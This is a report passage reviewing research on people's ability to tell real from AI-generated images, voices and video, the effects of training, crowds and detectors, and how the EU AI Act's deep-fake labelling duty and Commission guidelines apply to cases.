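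How natural a clone sounds may also depend on the speaker's accent. In *It's not a representation of me* (2025), crowdworkers rated recorded and cloned voices without knowing which were which. They rated some accents as more natural when cloned and others as more natural when recorded, and the pattern differed between the ElevenLabs and Speechify services. However, the differences between accents were not statistically significant.

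Listeners in the study by Cooke and colleagues did much worse, judging 53.7% of audio-only clips correctly. They were right 55.3% of the time when they spoke the language of the clip and 52.3% when they did not. The fakes in this study were older than the ElevenLabs clones, so better voice software cannot explain the lower score. The imitation news feed or the choice of clips may explain it.

### Video

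Sound helps people judge video. When Cooke and colleagues showed thirty of their clips both with and without sound, participants classified 55.9% correctly with sound and 50.7% without it. Participants classified 49.0% of clips correctly when both picture and sound were synthetic, but only 43.4% when a synthetic picture came with a genuine soundtrack, probably because those clips had fewer flaws to notice.

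The most encouraging results for video come from Groh and colleagues, who studied real and fabricated political speeches. Barrington and colleagues report that people in that study were right at least 80% of the time, and that they did worse with audio alone, though still better than chance. They also note that political speeches are unusual because most listeners know the speakers well and the speeches have a distinctive rhythm and content. Few viewers know the people in a crisis video that well.

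#### The edge over machines

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 1,901 undergraduates rated seventy ten-second videos of a person talking. They recognised 75% of the real videos and 50% of the fakes, or 63% overall. Two detection programs scored 49% and 39% on the same videos. On the faces in the first experiment, detection programs had scored 97% and 79%, while the students were at chance.

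This advantage over machines on video was limited from the start. The clips came from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a collection released in 2020 whose fakes are largely face swaps and other alterations to real footage. The researchers chose detectors that had not been trained on that collection so that the test would be independent. Most of the better detector's errors came from labeling real videos fake, which it did for 86% of them. In an earlier comparison that Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite, people and a machine were about equally accurate. Somoray and colleagues found that people beat the software in some studies and lost to it in others.

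#### Tests on Veo 3, Sora 2 and later generators

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips of nature, historical scenes and film-like scenes, half of them real. Designers made several versions of each AI clip and kept the best. Viewers were right 60% of the time. They recognized 79% of the clips LTX Video animated from a still image as AI, but only 43% of those Google's Veo 3 made from a text prompt. They also called 36% of the real clips AI, so their *d′* on Veo 3 was only about 0.18, where 0 is chance.

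Viewers in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues leaned slightly toward answering "real", calling fewer than half of the clips AI, although the paper concludes that they were biased toward assuming clips were synthetic. The exception to this lean was real footage of nature, which viewers called AI about as often as real.

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, ran a larger test with 973 American adults in November 2025. They generated everyday scenes with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, screened them for realism, and matched each with real footage of the same topic. They then chose the final 42 clips with a pilot test. Participants each watched 18 clips without sound and were right 62.5% of the time on average, with a *d′* of 0.66 and no clear bias toward either answer.

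For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took the first frame of real videos of wars, disasters and other emergencies and had nine generators continue the scene. Reviewers recognised 68.6% of the clips from open-source generators as AI-generated, but only 52.9% of those from commercial ones. The rate was 45.1% for Kling and 40.7% for Seedance 2.0. All five reviewers mistook 633 of the generated clips for real. These are hit rates only, so they don't measure how inclined the reviewers were to answer "real".

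*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) covers the newest generators. It is a benchmark of five-second silent clips in which one person speaks to a camera or an interviewer, with fakes from seven systems, including Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0 and Grok Imagine 1.0. People in the study recognised 52.6% of these fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two older collections of face swaps and talking heads. Their accuracy on real videos was about the same across all three collections.

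The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", overstates the result. People called 53% of the fake clips in the new benchmark fake, along with 24% of the real ones. That is a *d′* of about 0.77, slightly better than the students managed on the 2020 face swaps. People therefore had some ability to tell the difference, but they are a poor safeguard because they accepted almost half of the fakes.

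Smaller studies from 2026 also suggest that people can only partly tell real from synthetic media. In *Real or Synthetic?*, 36 observers watched two clips in succession and reliably picked out the synthetic one, which is easier than judging a single clip. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, crowdworkers who judged 96 videos from two collections of manipulated footage rarely doubted authentic videos but missed many of the manipulations. Combining ten people's judgments did not help when most of them had missed the same manipulation. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, some viewers said that unaltered videos had been digitally altered.

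#### Whether the edge has lasted

People still do at least as well as ordinary detection software on new video, mostly because the software does so badly. Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent detectors on their clips, scoring each by how often it would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video. The best scored 70% and the others between 44% and 64%. People's hit and false-alarm rates correspond to about 71% on this scale, if their impressions follow the usual bell curves of signal detection theory. But all nine detectors had been trained on an older collection of manipulated faces, so the test shows only how well that training carries over to new video. Software trained on video from current generators might well beat people.

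Seven conventional detectors did no better on the crisis videos, with average scores ranging from 44% to 57% across generators. Liang and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini model on a set that included the 633 clips that had fooled every reviewer, and it was right about 55% of the time. That result is weak evidence of whether Gemini or people are better, because the researchers chose the fakes that had fooled people.

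AI models do not always beat people at detecting synthetic still images. The four general-purpose models that Tan and colleagues tested never called a real photograph synthetic, and they averaged 72% accuracy with real and synthetic images weighted equally, against 65% for people. But they detected only 6% of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, while people detected 48.5%. The later study of AI models and young adults showed that the best models were better than people in their twenties at telling real faces from portraits generated by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3.

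### Differences between people

Older people generally do worse. In Kim and Kim's study, accuracy fell by 0.61 points for each year of age among phone users and by 0.23 points among computer users. The researchers suggest that small screens and uncontrolled viewing conditions make the task especially hard for older people, but they cannot show this because people chose their own devices and few older people used a computer. Cooke and colleagues also found that older participants did worse, especially on clips with sound, though age explained only 4% of the variation in scores. Older adults did worse in the Sora 2 and Veo 3 test too. The exception is the ElevenLabs matching experiment, in which the listener's age had no clear effect on answers.

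Kim and Kim found a sex difference only among phone users over fifty. Women scored eight points lower than men among those in their fifties and sixteen points lower among those in their sixties.

Older phone users rated their own ability to detect AI lower, and people who rated themselves lower did worse. In Kim and Kim's statistical model, this self-rated ability and how often people encountered AI content together accounted for about a fifth of the effect of age on scores. This does not show that raising people's confidence would improve their scores, because participants rated themselves after the test and may have given themselves lower ratings if they had found it hard.

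Xue and colleagues asked people to predict how many of the eighteen videos they would get right. The average prediction, 62%, almost exactly matched the average score, but few people predicted their own score well. The lowest-scoring quarter expected 59% and got 45%, while the top quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Luck explains some of this pattern. With only eighteen videos, the scores of equally able people would have a standard deviation of about eleven points, and the actual standard deviation was fourteen. Many people in the bottom quarter were therefore unlucky rather than overconfident.

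People who were overconfident in their judgments were more willing to share videos they thought were real and less willing to share those they thought were AI-generated. They also tended to classify more videos as real.

Knowing about AI has at most a small effect on how well people tell real from synthetic media. Cooke and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between people who said they were unfamiliar with synthetic media (51.1%) and those who said they were highly familiar with it (51.9%). Xue and colleagues found that people who reported more AI use and AI literacy did better, but also overestimated their own ability more than others did. General thinking skills matter little too. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues measured students' analytical thinking, mood, internet skills and other traits, and found that none predicted who would do well with faces. With videos, these measures together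 explained about a tenth of the differences in performance.

People may not have one general ability to spot fakes. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that participants did better than chance at classifying both faces and voices, but concluded that the ability is specific to the medium. If so, someone who is good at spotting generated faces will not necessarily notice a cloned voice.

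### Better fakes and harder tests

The next table compares the studies on a common scale, *d′*. Each value is calculated from a study's overall rates, except that Xue and colleagues averaged the values for individual people.

| Study | Fakes | Real items recognised | Fakes caught | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, faces | StyleGAN2, flawed images removed | 67% | 31% | −0.06 |
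| Cooke and colleagues, all media | Public tools, by early 2024 | 65% | 39% | 0.09 |
| Pavão, people | Midjourney v7, hand-picked | 56% | 52% | 0.19 |
| Kim and Kim, portraits, phone users | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 85% | 84% | 2.0 |
| Tan and colleagues, evidence photos | Six generators, no selection | 64% | 65% | 0.76 |
| Barrington and colleagues, voices | ElevenLabs | 67% | 61% | 0.73 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, video | Altered footage from 2020 | 75% | 50% | 0.67 |
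| Sarfraz and colleagues, video | Veo 3 clips only, best versions | 64% | 43% | 0.18 |
| Xue and colleagues, video | Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, screened | 63% | 62% | 0.66 |
| Shykula and colleagues, video | Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0 and five others | 76% | 53% | 0.77 |

These figures did not fall steadily as generators improved. The oldest image generator in the table produced the faces that people found hardest to tell from real ones, and the easiest fakes to spot were portraits from 2025. People told altered footage from 2020 apart from real footage about as well as they did the newest clips.

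The choice of test items explains much of this, as with Pavão's hand-picked pictures. It also matters among fakes of the same generation. In a 2020 study cited by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, Korshunov and Marcel sorted deepfake videos by difficulty, and people detected 71% of the easy ones but only 25% of the very difficult ones. That 46-point gap is as large as the one between the best and worst generators in the study of evidence photographs, so a researcher can get a much lower detection rate by choosing the hardest fakes.

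The effect of better generators is visible only within a study that holds everything else fixed. Tan and colleagues come closest, since they gave each generator the same prompts and did not select among the outputs. Detection ranged from 93% to 48.5%, depending on the generator. Liang and colleagues gave nine video generators the same first frames and prompts, and the commercial ones fooled people much more often. Their result also suggests that the model matters more than the method. In the test by Sarfraz and colleagues, people easily spotted clips that LTX Video had animated from a still image, but Seedance 2.0 used the same method on the crisis scenes and fooled reviewers most of the time.

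These comparisons are between strong and weak generators available at about the same time. Shykula and colleagues compared newer fakes with older ones and found a drop of 17 to 22 points for the newer ones. If people recognised the real videos equally well in all three collections, *d′* fell from between 1.2 and 1.4 on the older ones to about 0.8. The kind of fake may explain some of this drop. The older collections consist largely of swapped or reanimated faces, which can leave traces where the altered face meets the original footage. A scene generated from scratch has no such boundary.

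Viewers may also be getting better at recognising AI pictures, as Kim and Kim suggest, which would hide some of the improvement in the generators. To separate changes in viewers from changes in generators, researchers would have to repeat the same procedure every year, with the same rule for choosing items, and show the old fakes to new viewers alongside the new ones. None of these studies did that.

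## What makes people better at telling

People score better with help such as practice with feedback, AI support or software that exaggerates a fake's distortions. In the meta-analysis *As good as chance*, fifteen results from people who had help averaged 65% accuracy, compared with 56% for all results together. But a score can rise because sensitivity (*d′*) improves or only because people grow more suspicious (*c* falls). When half the test items are fake and people start out leaning toward "real", either change improves accuracy. In a feed where nearly everything is real, extra suspicion mostly makes people doubt genuine recordings.

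### Short lessons

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. One group read tips on five kinds of error in AI images: wrong anatomy, an over-polished look, objects or text that make no sense, impossible shadows and reflections, and implausible scenes. A second group read the same tips, each with an AI image that showed the error. A third played a timed game of finding the error, a fourth practised on ten images with feedback, and a fifth read a paragraph on how generators work. All five groups, and a sixth that had no lesson, then judged fifteen images, ten of them AI-generated. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 600 new people. The values of *d′* below come from the group averages.

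| Lesson | AI images caught | Real images recognised | *d′* | AI images caught (repeat) | Real images recognised (repeat) | *d′* (repeat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 84% | 1.28 | 68% | 83% | 1.45 |
| Written tips | 69% | 83% | 1.44 | 80% | 78% | 1.59 |
| Tips with example images | 74% | 80% | 1.49 | 81% | 83% | 1.84 |
| Game | 66% | 81% | 1.30 | 78% | 75% | 1.43 |
| Practice with feedback | 60% | 84% | 1.26 | 69% | 85% | 1.54 |
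| How generators work | 64% | 84% | 1.37 | 72% | 80% | 1.43 |

Tips with example images worked best in both experiments. They raised sensitivity (*d′*) but also made people more suspicious. In the first experiment, the bias towards answering "real" (*c*) fell from 0.35 to 0.09. That change alone would have raised the share of AI images caught from 61% to about 71%, which is most of the rise to the 74% that people reached. The game more clearly raised suspicion. In the repeat, its players caught nine points more of the AI images but recognised nine points fewer of the real ones, so their *d′* did not improve.

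Geissler and colleagues' data cannot establish their conclusion that the lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images. Their test of whether any loss was smaller than five points was inconclusive for every lesson in the first experiment. For the tips with example images, the data were compatible with a loss of up to nine points.

The gains also faded. Two weeks later, people who had seen the example images caught 68% of AI images, against 64% for the group with no lesson, a difference that could be due to chance. In the repeat experiment, the gap was still significant, at 78% against 69%. No other lesson had a significant effect after two weeks in either experiment.

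Examples without explanation have a mixed record. Ten practice images with feedback had no reliable effect here, but a few extra examples did help participants in a study by Li and colleagues. Afterwards they caught 56% of AI images instead of 42%, and recognised 82% of real ones instead of 78%. Mai and colleagues found that hearing examples beforehand made little difference with cloned voices. Listeners would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip 74% of the time without examples and 76% of the time with them.

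### Half an hour with intelligence analysts

In 2024, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues gave a longer lesson to 32 US government analysts. They published the results in June 2026 as *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute session with an expert, and judged 40 more. The analysts could zoom in and take as long as they liked, and spent an average of 27 seconds per image.

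The session used 50 AI images and seven real ones, and covered the same five kinds of error as the short lessons. The real images had ordinary photographic flaws, such as compression marks and poor focus, so that analysts would not treat every flaw as a sign of AI. The expert also told them to look for details that generators usually cannot produce, which would be evidence that a picture was real.

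The researchers divided the test images into sets A and B. Half of the analysts saw A before the session and B after it, and the others saw them in the opposite order. Averaging the two groups, using the rounded estimates in the paper, gives these rates:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real images recognised | 64% | 67% |
| AI images caught | 78% | 86% |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 76% |

The paper's abstract gives a different account, in which accuracy rose by 14.2 points on real images and by 9 points overall. These figures come from a statistical term that does not measure the effect of training. Write *A*₀ and *A*₁ for accuracy on set A before and after training, and *B*₀ and *B*₁ for set B. The group that saw B first changed by *A*₁ − *B*₀, and the group that saw A first changed by *B*₁ − *A*₀. The paper reports the difference between these changes:

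(*A*₁ − *B*₀) − (*B*₁ − *A*₀) = (*A*₀ + *A*₁) − (*B*₀ + *B*₁).

The difference between the two groups' changes is positive whenever set A is easier than set B, even if the training did nothing. The effect of training is the average of those changes. On real images, one group improved from 61% to 71% and the other fell from 67% to 63%. The difference between the changes is 14 points, but their average is a gain of 3 points.

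The training still worked. The researchers' analysis of *d′* and *c*, which averages over the two groups correctly, found that *d′* rose by 0.36 with no reliable change in *c*. The analysts caught more AI images without losing accuracy on real ones, but the claim that they mainly got better at recognising real photographs does not hold up.

Every analyst attended the session, so some of the gain could have come from practice on the first 40 images. Practice probably explains little of the gain, since the group that got no lesson in Geissler and colleagues' experiment did not improve between its two tests, and people who played several rounds of Pavão's test barely improved. The researchers did not retest the analysts later, so nobody knows how long the gain lasted.

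### Super-recognizers

Gray and colleagues trained super-recognizers for about five minutes. Participants saw six generated faces with the flaws pointed out, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, practised on ten faces with feedback, and then saw the six examples again. Separate groups took the same test with and without training.

Untrained super-recognizers caught 41% of the generated faces and trained ones caught 64%, while *d′* (where 0 is chance) rose from 0.02 to 0.74. Calculating from the average *d′* and *c*, both groups called a bit more than a third of real faces fake, so training did not reduce accuracy on real faces. Ordinary participants caught 31% of generated faces without training and 51% with it, but their *d′* only rose from −0.49 to −0.07. Training stopped them from judging generated faces real more often than real ones, but they still did no better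 than chance.

The gain also appeared in the side-by-side version of the test, where suspicion alone doesn't help. Super-recognizers picked the fake 64% of the time with training and 54% without it. Ordinary participants did so 48% of the time with training and 42% without it. Trained people also spent nearly twice as long on each face when faces were shown one at a time, so slowing down may explain part of the improvement.

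Other face training has made people more suspicious as well as more skilled. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues that Kamali and colleagues describe, the share of generated faces people caught rose by nearly 20 points, but the share of real faces they recognised fell by 5 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of real faces in their training material. Comparisons between studies give this some support, since the analysts' session and the super-recognizers' practice both included real images and neither made people noticeably worse at recognising them.

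### Newer generators

The analysts' gain will probably shrink as generators improve. Their training examples came from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly as they were in 2024, and the test images came from generators of the same period. The training taught people to find flaws, so it will help less if fewer flaws remain. Gray and colleagues recount similar research on "morphs", passport-style photographs that blend two people's faces. Training helped when researchers left blurred hair and jawlines in the images, but had no effect when other researchers removed those flaws and taught people to look for subtler signs, such as overly smooth skin. Gray and colleagues expect the benefit of training on generated faces to shrink in the same way.

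Lessons based mostly on one image generator can help people judge images from others of about the same age. Geissler and colleagues made most of their example images with DALL-E 3, and their lesson helped people with test images that included viral fakes and Midjourney output. None of these studies tested whether training on one generation of tools helps people with the next.

### Crowds

Averaging many people's answers also raises sensitivity, because it cancels mistakes that differ from person to person, though not mistakes that people share. When Mai and colleagues averaged all their listeners' answers to each voice clip, a random fake was rated more suspicious than a random real clip about 95% of the time, up from about 75% for individual listeners. The averaged answers matched the best automated detector.

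Manipulated videos are harder for crowds to judge. If most viewers are wrong about an item, as they were about some of the manipulations in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, adding viewers makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Gray and colleagues cite one study in which crowds spotted generated faces better than individuals did and another in which they did not.

The best-known comparison of crowds and software is now mainly of historical interest, because both would face much harder fakes today. In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2022) tested 15,016 people on videos from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a collection released in 2020. Their detector had won the challenge's competition against more than 2,000 other entries. On a sample of the videos, the crowd's average answer was right for 74% to 80%, according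 to the review by Somoray and colleagues, and the detector was right for 80%.

#### The r/RealOrAI community

People in a crowd can also argue with each other and look for evidence. Elmas studied this in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026), using about a year of posts from r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members judge whether pictures and videos are real. Some members challenge the others with items whose origin they already know. A bot privately collects the answer from the poster and publishes it after twelve hours, with a score that summarises what commenters believed.

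For 285 such posts, Elmas had both a score and a confirmed answer. The community was right about 72% of them. It caught 80% of the AI posts but also judged 33% of the real ones to be AI, which gives a *d′* of about 1.3 and a bias toward answering "AI". Most laboratory tests find the opposite bias. The forum's bias may come from the kind of person who joins or from the tricky items that members choose to post.

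The community also became more suspicious over the year, with the odds that it would call a real post AI growing by about 16% a month. Its accuracy on AI posts seems to have risen at a similar rate, so overall accuracy did not change reliably. After a year of practice and feedback, members were more likely to call a post AI but not clearly better at telling AI posts from real ones, although improvements in the generators may have hidden some learning.

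Discussion may help, but the evidence is limited. On the 27 posts with at least four comments that gave reasons, the majority of those commenters was right 85% of the time, but the sample is small, and posts that attract more explanation may be easier. In a discussion, a single member can settle the question by finding the original source. Only 4% of the comments that gave reasons cited a source or a search, but 21% of the bot's summaries of whole discussions mentioned one. Most of those summaries concern posts whose true origin nobody confirmed, so they can't be used to measure how often the sources led to the right answer.

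### General warnings

A general warning tells viewers that fakes are in circulation but not which items are fake. Somoray and colleagues describe an experiment in which a warning that a video might be a deepfake made viewers doubt real and fake videos alike. In another, people who received no warning were less likely to question a deepfake. Both results are consistent with warnings lowering the threshold for calling something fake without changing *d′*. So is the test with Tom Cruise clips, in which many warned viewers suspected genuine clips.

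The little evidence available suggests that warnings don't make viewers better at telling real from fake, either because viewers don't look more carefully or because looking harder doesn't help unless they know what to look for. Somoray and colleagues report that in one study neither telling people about the dangers of deepfakes nor paying them for correct answers improved detection. Mood can also make people more suspicious without making them more accurate. When Groh and colleagues made some participants angry, overall accuracy stayed the same, but the angry participants mistook real videos for fakes more often.

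### A detector's verdict

Detection software can help people tell fake videos from real ones. In the second part of the 2022 study by Groh and colleagues, participants judged a video, saw the detector's estimate of how likely it was to be fake, and could then change their answer. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) summarises the scores as 66% for people alone, 65% for the detector and 73% for people who had seen its estimate. The combination could beat both because people and software made different kinds of mistakes.

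These scores reflect both confidence and correctness, so part of the rise may come from people becoming more confident in answers they already had right. Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg, in *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), also point out that the study's paid participants all saw the verdicts, so there was no unaided group for comparison.

Groh and colleagues found that people's accuracy often dropped when the detector was wrong. People did not reliably recognise its errors, so they followed some of them. Whether a detector's verdict helps therefore depends on how accurate the detector is on the items the viewer sees, and detectors have done badly on recent video.

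A poor detector can also make people doubt real media. Viewers who trusted the better of the two detectors that Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tested on video would doubt most of the genuine footage they saw. A detector that rarely flags real items carries much less of this risk. A check for a known watermark is one example, but it misses fakes without the watermark. The people in the study by Groh and colleagues also knew that they were looking for fakes. *Diverse Misinformation* found that viewers who weren't told to look for fakes were right 51% of the time, and nobody has established how much a detector would help them.

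### What public education can do alone

Suppose again that 5% of the images in a feed are AI-generated, and that people judge the images at the rates in Geissler and colleagues' first experiment. Out of 1,000 images, someone who has had no lesson catches 31 of the 50 AI images and wrongly doubts 152 real ones. Someone who has just studied the tips with example images catches 37 and wrongly doubts 190. In both cases, about one in six suspicions is correct. At the rates in the repeat experiment, the lesson raises the share of correct suspicions from 18% to 20%.

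Rule-makers can therefore expect a good lesson to help people catch somewhat more fakes for a few weeks, but not to make them much more likely to be right when they suspect a fake. Even right after the best lesson, people who were looking for fakes mistook 19% to 26% of AI images for real ones. After half an hour of expert training, and with plenty of time per image, the intelligence analysts still mistook about 14%. Few members of the public will get that much training, and most scroll past a picture in a second or two.

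Lessons also need regular updating and repetition. Gray and colleagues mention a face-training procedure whose effect lasted at least 20 days, but most studies have not checked for that long. General awareness is a poor substitute for training. In *Diverse Misinformation*, people who already knew what a deepfake was did only slightly better than those who did not. Training also helped with video in two studies that Somoray and colleagues reviewed, but the review's searches ended in 2023, before the current video generators.

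Education could instead teach people to check sources, which should stay useful after any particular generator's flaws are gone. Kamali and colleagues describe a case from December 2025, when someone posted an AI image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster after a small earthquake in England. Network Rail stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, which delayed 32 services. Ordinary viewers can't inspect a bridge and have to rely on searching, which can mislead them. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment in which searching online to check a false news story could make people more likely to believe it. Most experiments on synthetic media measure only how well people judge an item by looking or listening. Geissler and colleagues asked participants whether they had looked the images up, and counted a yes as failing an honesty check.

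## Deciding which content must be labelled

Even trained viewers miss many fakes, so lawmakers and platforms put the burden of disclosure on the people who make and post synthetic media. They rarely require a label on everything. Most of their rules have a realism trigger, meaning they require disclosure only when people could mistake the synthetic content for real. A fake news photograph needs a label under such a rule, but an AI cartoon does not. The person applying the rule knows the item is synthetic and has to guess how it will look to people who don't.

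### The European Union's definition

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed realism trigger. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a "deep fake" to disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content. Article 3(60) defines a deep fake by four criteria, all of which the content must meet. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how its officials interpret each criterion. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the national authorities that enforce the Act will probably use them as a starting point.

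The content must first resemble its subject, and Recital 134, in the Act's explanatory preamble, narrows this to content that "appreciably resembles" it. The Commission takes this to mean a high level of similarity, not necessarily an exact copy. The person responsible for the content compares it with the subject and considers how far it reproduces the subject's distinctive features.

The subject must also be "existing", which the Commission takes to cover anyone or anything that exists, could plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed. A literal reading would exclude portraits of people who never lived, which many experiments on AI faces used. The Commission argues that a narrower reading would defeat the rule's purpose, because invented people and events can deceive just as copies of real ones can. Dragons, elephants driving cars and people flying without mechanical help remain outside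 the definition.

This is probably the part of the guidelines most open to challenge in court, because it stretches the ordinary meaning of the word. It also changes what resemblance means, because an invented person has no original to compare with the picture. The figure only has to look like a real human being.

The subject must then be a person, object, place, entity or event. Nearly any picture that depicts something meets this criterion. "Persons" includes realistic avatars and cloned voices, "objects" ranges from buildings to consumer goods, "entities" means animals and other living things, and "events" includes historical scenes. The Commission does not list this criterion separately on its [question-and-answer page](https://digital-strategy.ec.europa.eu).

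Most cases therefore depend on whether the content would falsely appear "authentic or truthful". The Commission reads these words as authenticity and veracity, and because "or" joins them, a false appearance of either is enough. The AI picture of soldiers leading Maduro from an aircraft accompanied true news of his capture, but it meets the definition because it is not a real photograph. The 2003 photograph of Saddam Hussein that people passed off as Maduro falls outside the definition because AI was not used to make or alter it.

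Under the guidelines, a video can count as a deep fake even if nobody intends to deceive. They list the example of a video in which a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates employees on the year's results. The executive may have approved every word, but employees would think they were watching a recording of the real person.

#### Context and audience

Photorealism makes content more likely to count as a deep fake, but the Commission also considers the message, where the content will appear, and what its audience expects. Cinemagoers do not expect a film's scenery to be authentic, so AI backgrounds and special effects are unlikely to create a false appearance. AI-generated actors, replicas of dead actors and digital de-aging probably do create one, because they change an essential part of what the audience thinks it is watching.

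The Commission says that whoever is responsible for labelling a deep fake must consider the audience they can reasonably foresee, including any children, elderly people and others who know little about AI. Content may need a label even if it would appear authentic only to those people. For the separate rule that chatbots must identify themselves, the Commission considers an average person who is reasonably well informed and observant, but it rejects that standard for deep fakes.

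This is a demanding standard. Among phone users in Kim and Kim's portrait test, scores declined by about 24 points between the ages of 30 and 70. Some viewers will be fooled by almost anything, as a few were by even the easiest generator to detect in Tan and colleagues' test. The Commission does not say what share of an audience has to be at risk, so a cautious company could conclude that almost any photorealistic picture of a plausible scene needs a label.

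However, the company does not have to consider people who receive the content only because someone else shared it. If it shows a video only to subscribers or in a staff newsletter, it does not have to assume that the general public will see it.

#### Edits too small to matter

AI edits to a real recording may change too little to create a false appearance. The Commission's examples include colour correction, noise reduction, cosmetic adjustments and removing a passer-by from the background. It says the effect depends on context, so replacing the background of a product photograph for aesthetic reasons is likely to be minor, while substantial changes to the background of a news photograph may not be.

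*What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024), written before the guidelines, describes a hard case, Google's Best Take feature, which swaps faces in a group photograph so that everyone is smiling with their eyes open. Under the Commission's approach, a wedding photographer could probably treat this as cosmetic, but a newspaper that used it on a picture of ministers at a tense summit probably could not, because the ministers' expressions are part of the news.

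### Who has to label

The duty falls on "deployers", people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, except for purely personal, non-professional activity. Someone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as professional. Private individuals do not have to label deep fakes they generate and spread on social media, including pictures like the doctored one of Chávez's bombed mausoleum, which would meet the Act's definition of a deep fake.

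An advertising agency that decides to use AI in a campaign is a deployer, but a client that only commissions the campaign is not. Platforms that only host other people's content are not deployers either, although the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve labels. The rules also apply to companies outside the EU if they foresee that people in the EU will see the content, and posting it on the open internet meets that condition.

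Article 50(4) also requires labels on AI-written text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The deep fake rule has no such exception, so newspapers must label deep fake pictures even if an editor has checked them. The rule does exempt uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime.

#### Why invisible marks are not enough

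Article 50(2) separately requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output. This duty doesn't depend on realism, so it generally covers a picture of a dragon as well as a fake news photograph. A deployer cannot rely on those marks to satisfy Article 50(4), because people must be able to see or hear the disclosure without a tool or any extra step, and by the time they first encounter the content. A deployer may use a platform's own labelling tool if the resulting label meets that standard.

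#### Art and satire

Deep fakes in "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works still need disclosure, but in a way that does not spoil the work. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) allows a cinema, for instance, to put the notice in the opening credits or on the ticket.

The Commission reads "evidently" strictly. If the audience could be unsure whether something is satire, the ordinary duty applies. The Commission treats a work that is both informative and creative as informative. A manipulated image that puts a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock a policy qualifies for the lighter duty, but a realistic AI video of the Holocaust on public social media does not.

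### Three cases

Suppose a campaign firm generates a video of a real politician addressing a crowd, using the politician's face and voice. The firm has to label it because it shows an existing person and an event, and viewers would take it for a recording. The label is required even if the politician agreed to the video and believes every word, since the speech never took place. An evidently satirical version would fall under the lighter duty. If a supporter made the video privately, the Act would not require a label.

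The rule would cover an invented politician, because a plausible person counts as existing. The Commission's example is a video of "an individual resembling a politician".

The Commission lists an AI picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower among its examples of content that is not a deep fake. The picture may reproduce the tower perfectly, but a flying sphinx defies nature, and viewers would not take the scene for an event that happened. Photorealism alone is therefore not enough to require a label. An equally realistic picture of smoke and flames over the tower would need one, because the tower could burn.

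The Commission treats impossible creatures, such as the sphinx, as outside "existing" subjects when they have no potential to mislead. The rule about foreseeable audiences therefore does not require a label merely because young children might believe in the sphinx. A deployer can usually decide, without surveying children, whether a creature has the potential to mislead.

A manufacturer photographs a real car and uses AI to place it on a mountain road. The road is plausible and looks real, so the picture meets the first three criteria. But the Commission says it is not a deep fake as long as the advertisement is unlikely to mislead people about the car, its characteristics or its use. The invented road makes little difference to what viewers understand about the car.

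The answer changes if AI makes the paintwork glossier than it is in real life. It probably also changes if the road is a steep, flooded track that the car could not handle, because the background would then mislead people about what the car can be used for. This reasoning is sensible for advertising, but it narrows the definition, because strictly speaking the first picture also falsely appears to be an authentic photograph of a car on a road. The Commission is in effect asking whether the false appearance concerns something that matters to the audience, and two careful companies could disagree about that.

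### Deadlines, fines and the code of practice

A deployer who fails to label a deep fake risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone who believes a deployer has broken the rule can complain to them.

Deep fakes made before 2 August 2026 need no label. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July, also gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. That extension, which has now expired, did not cover visible labels.

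The Commission published its voluntary code of practice on 10 June. According to the law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission formally found the code adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed that finding the next day. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow the code. Companies that do not sign have to show that their own methods are adequate, and can expect more requests for information.

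By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 219 had signed the section for deployers, including Lufthansa, Getty Images and the Lithuanian news site 15min. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the section for providers.

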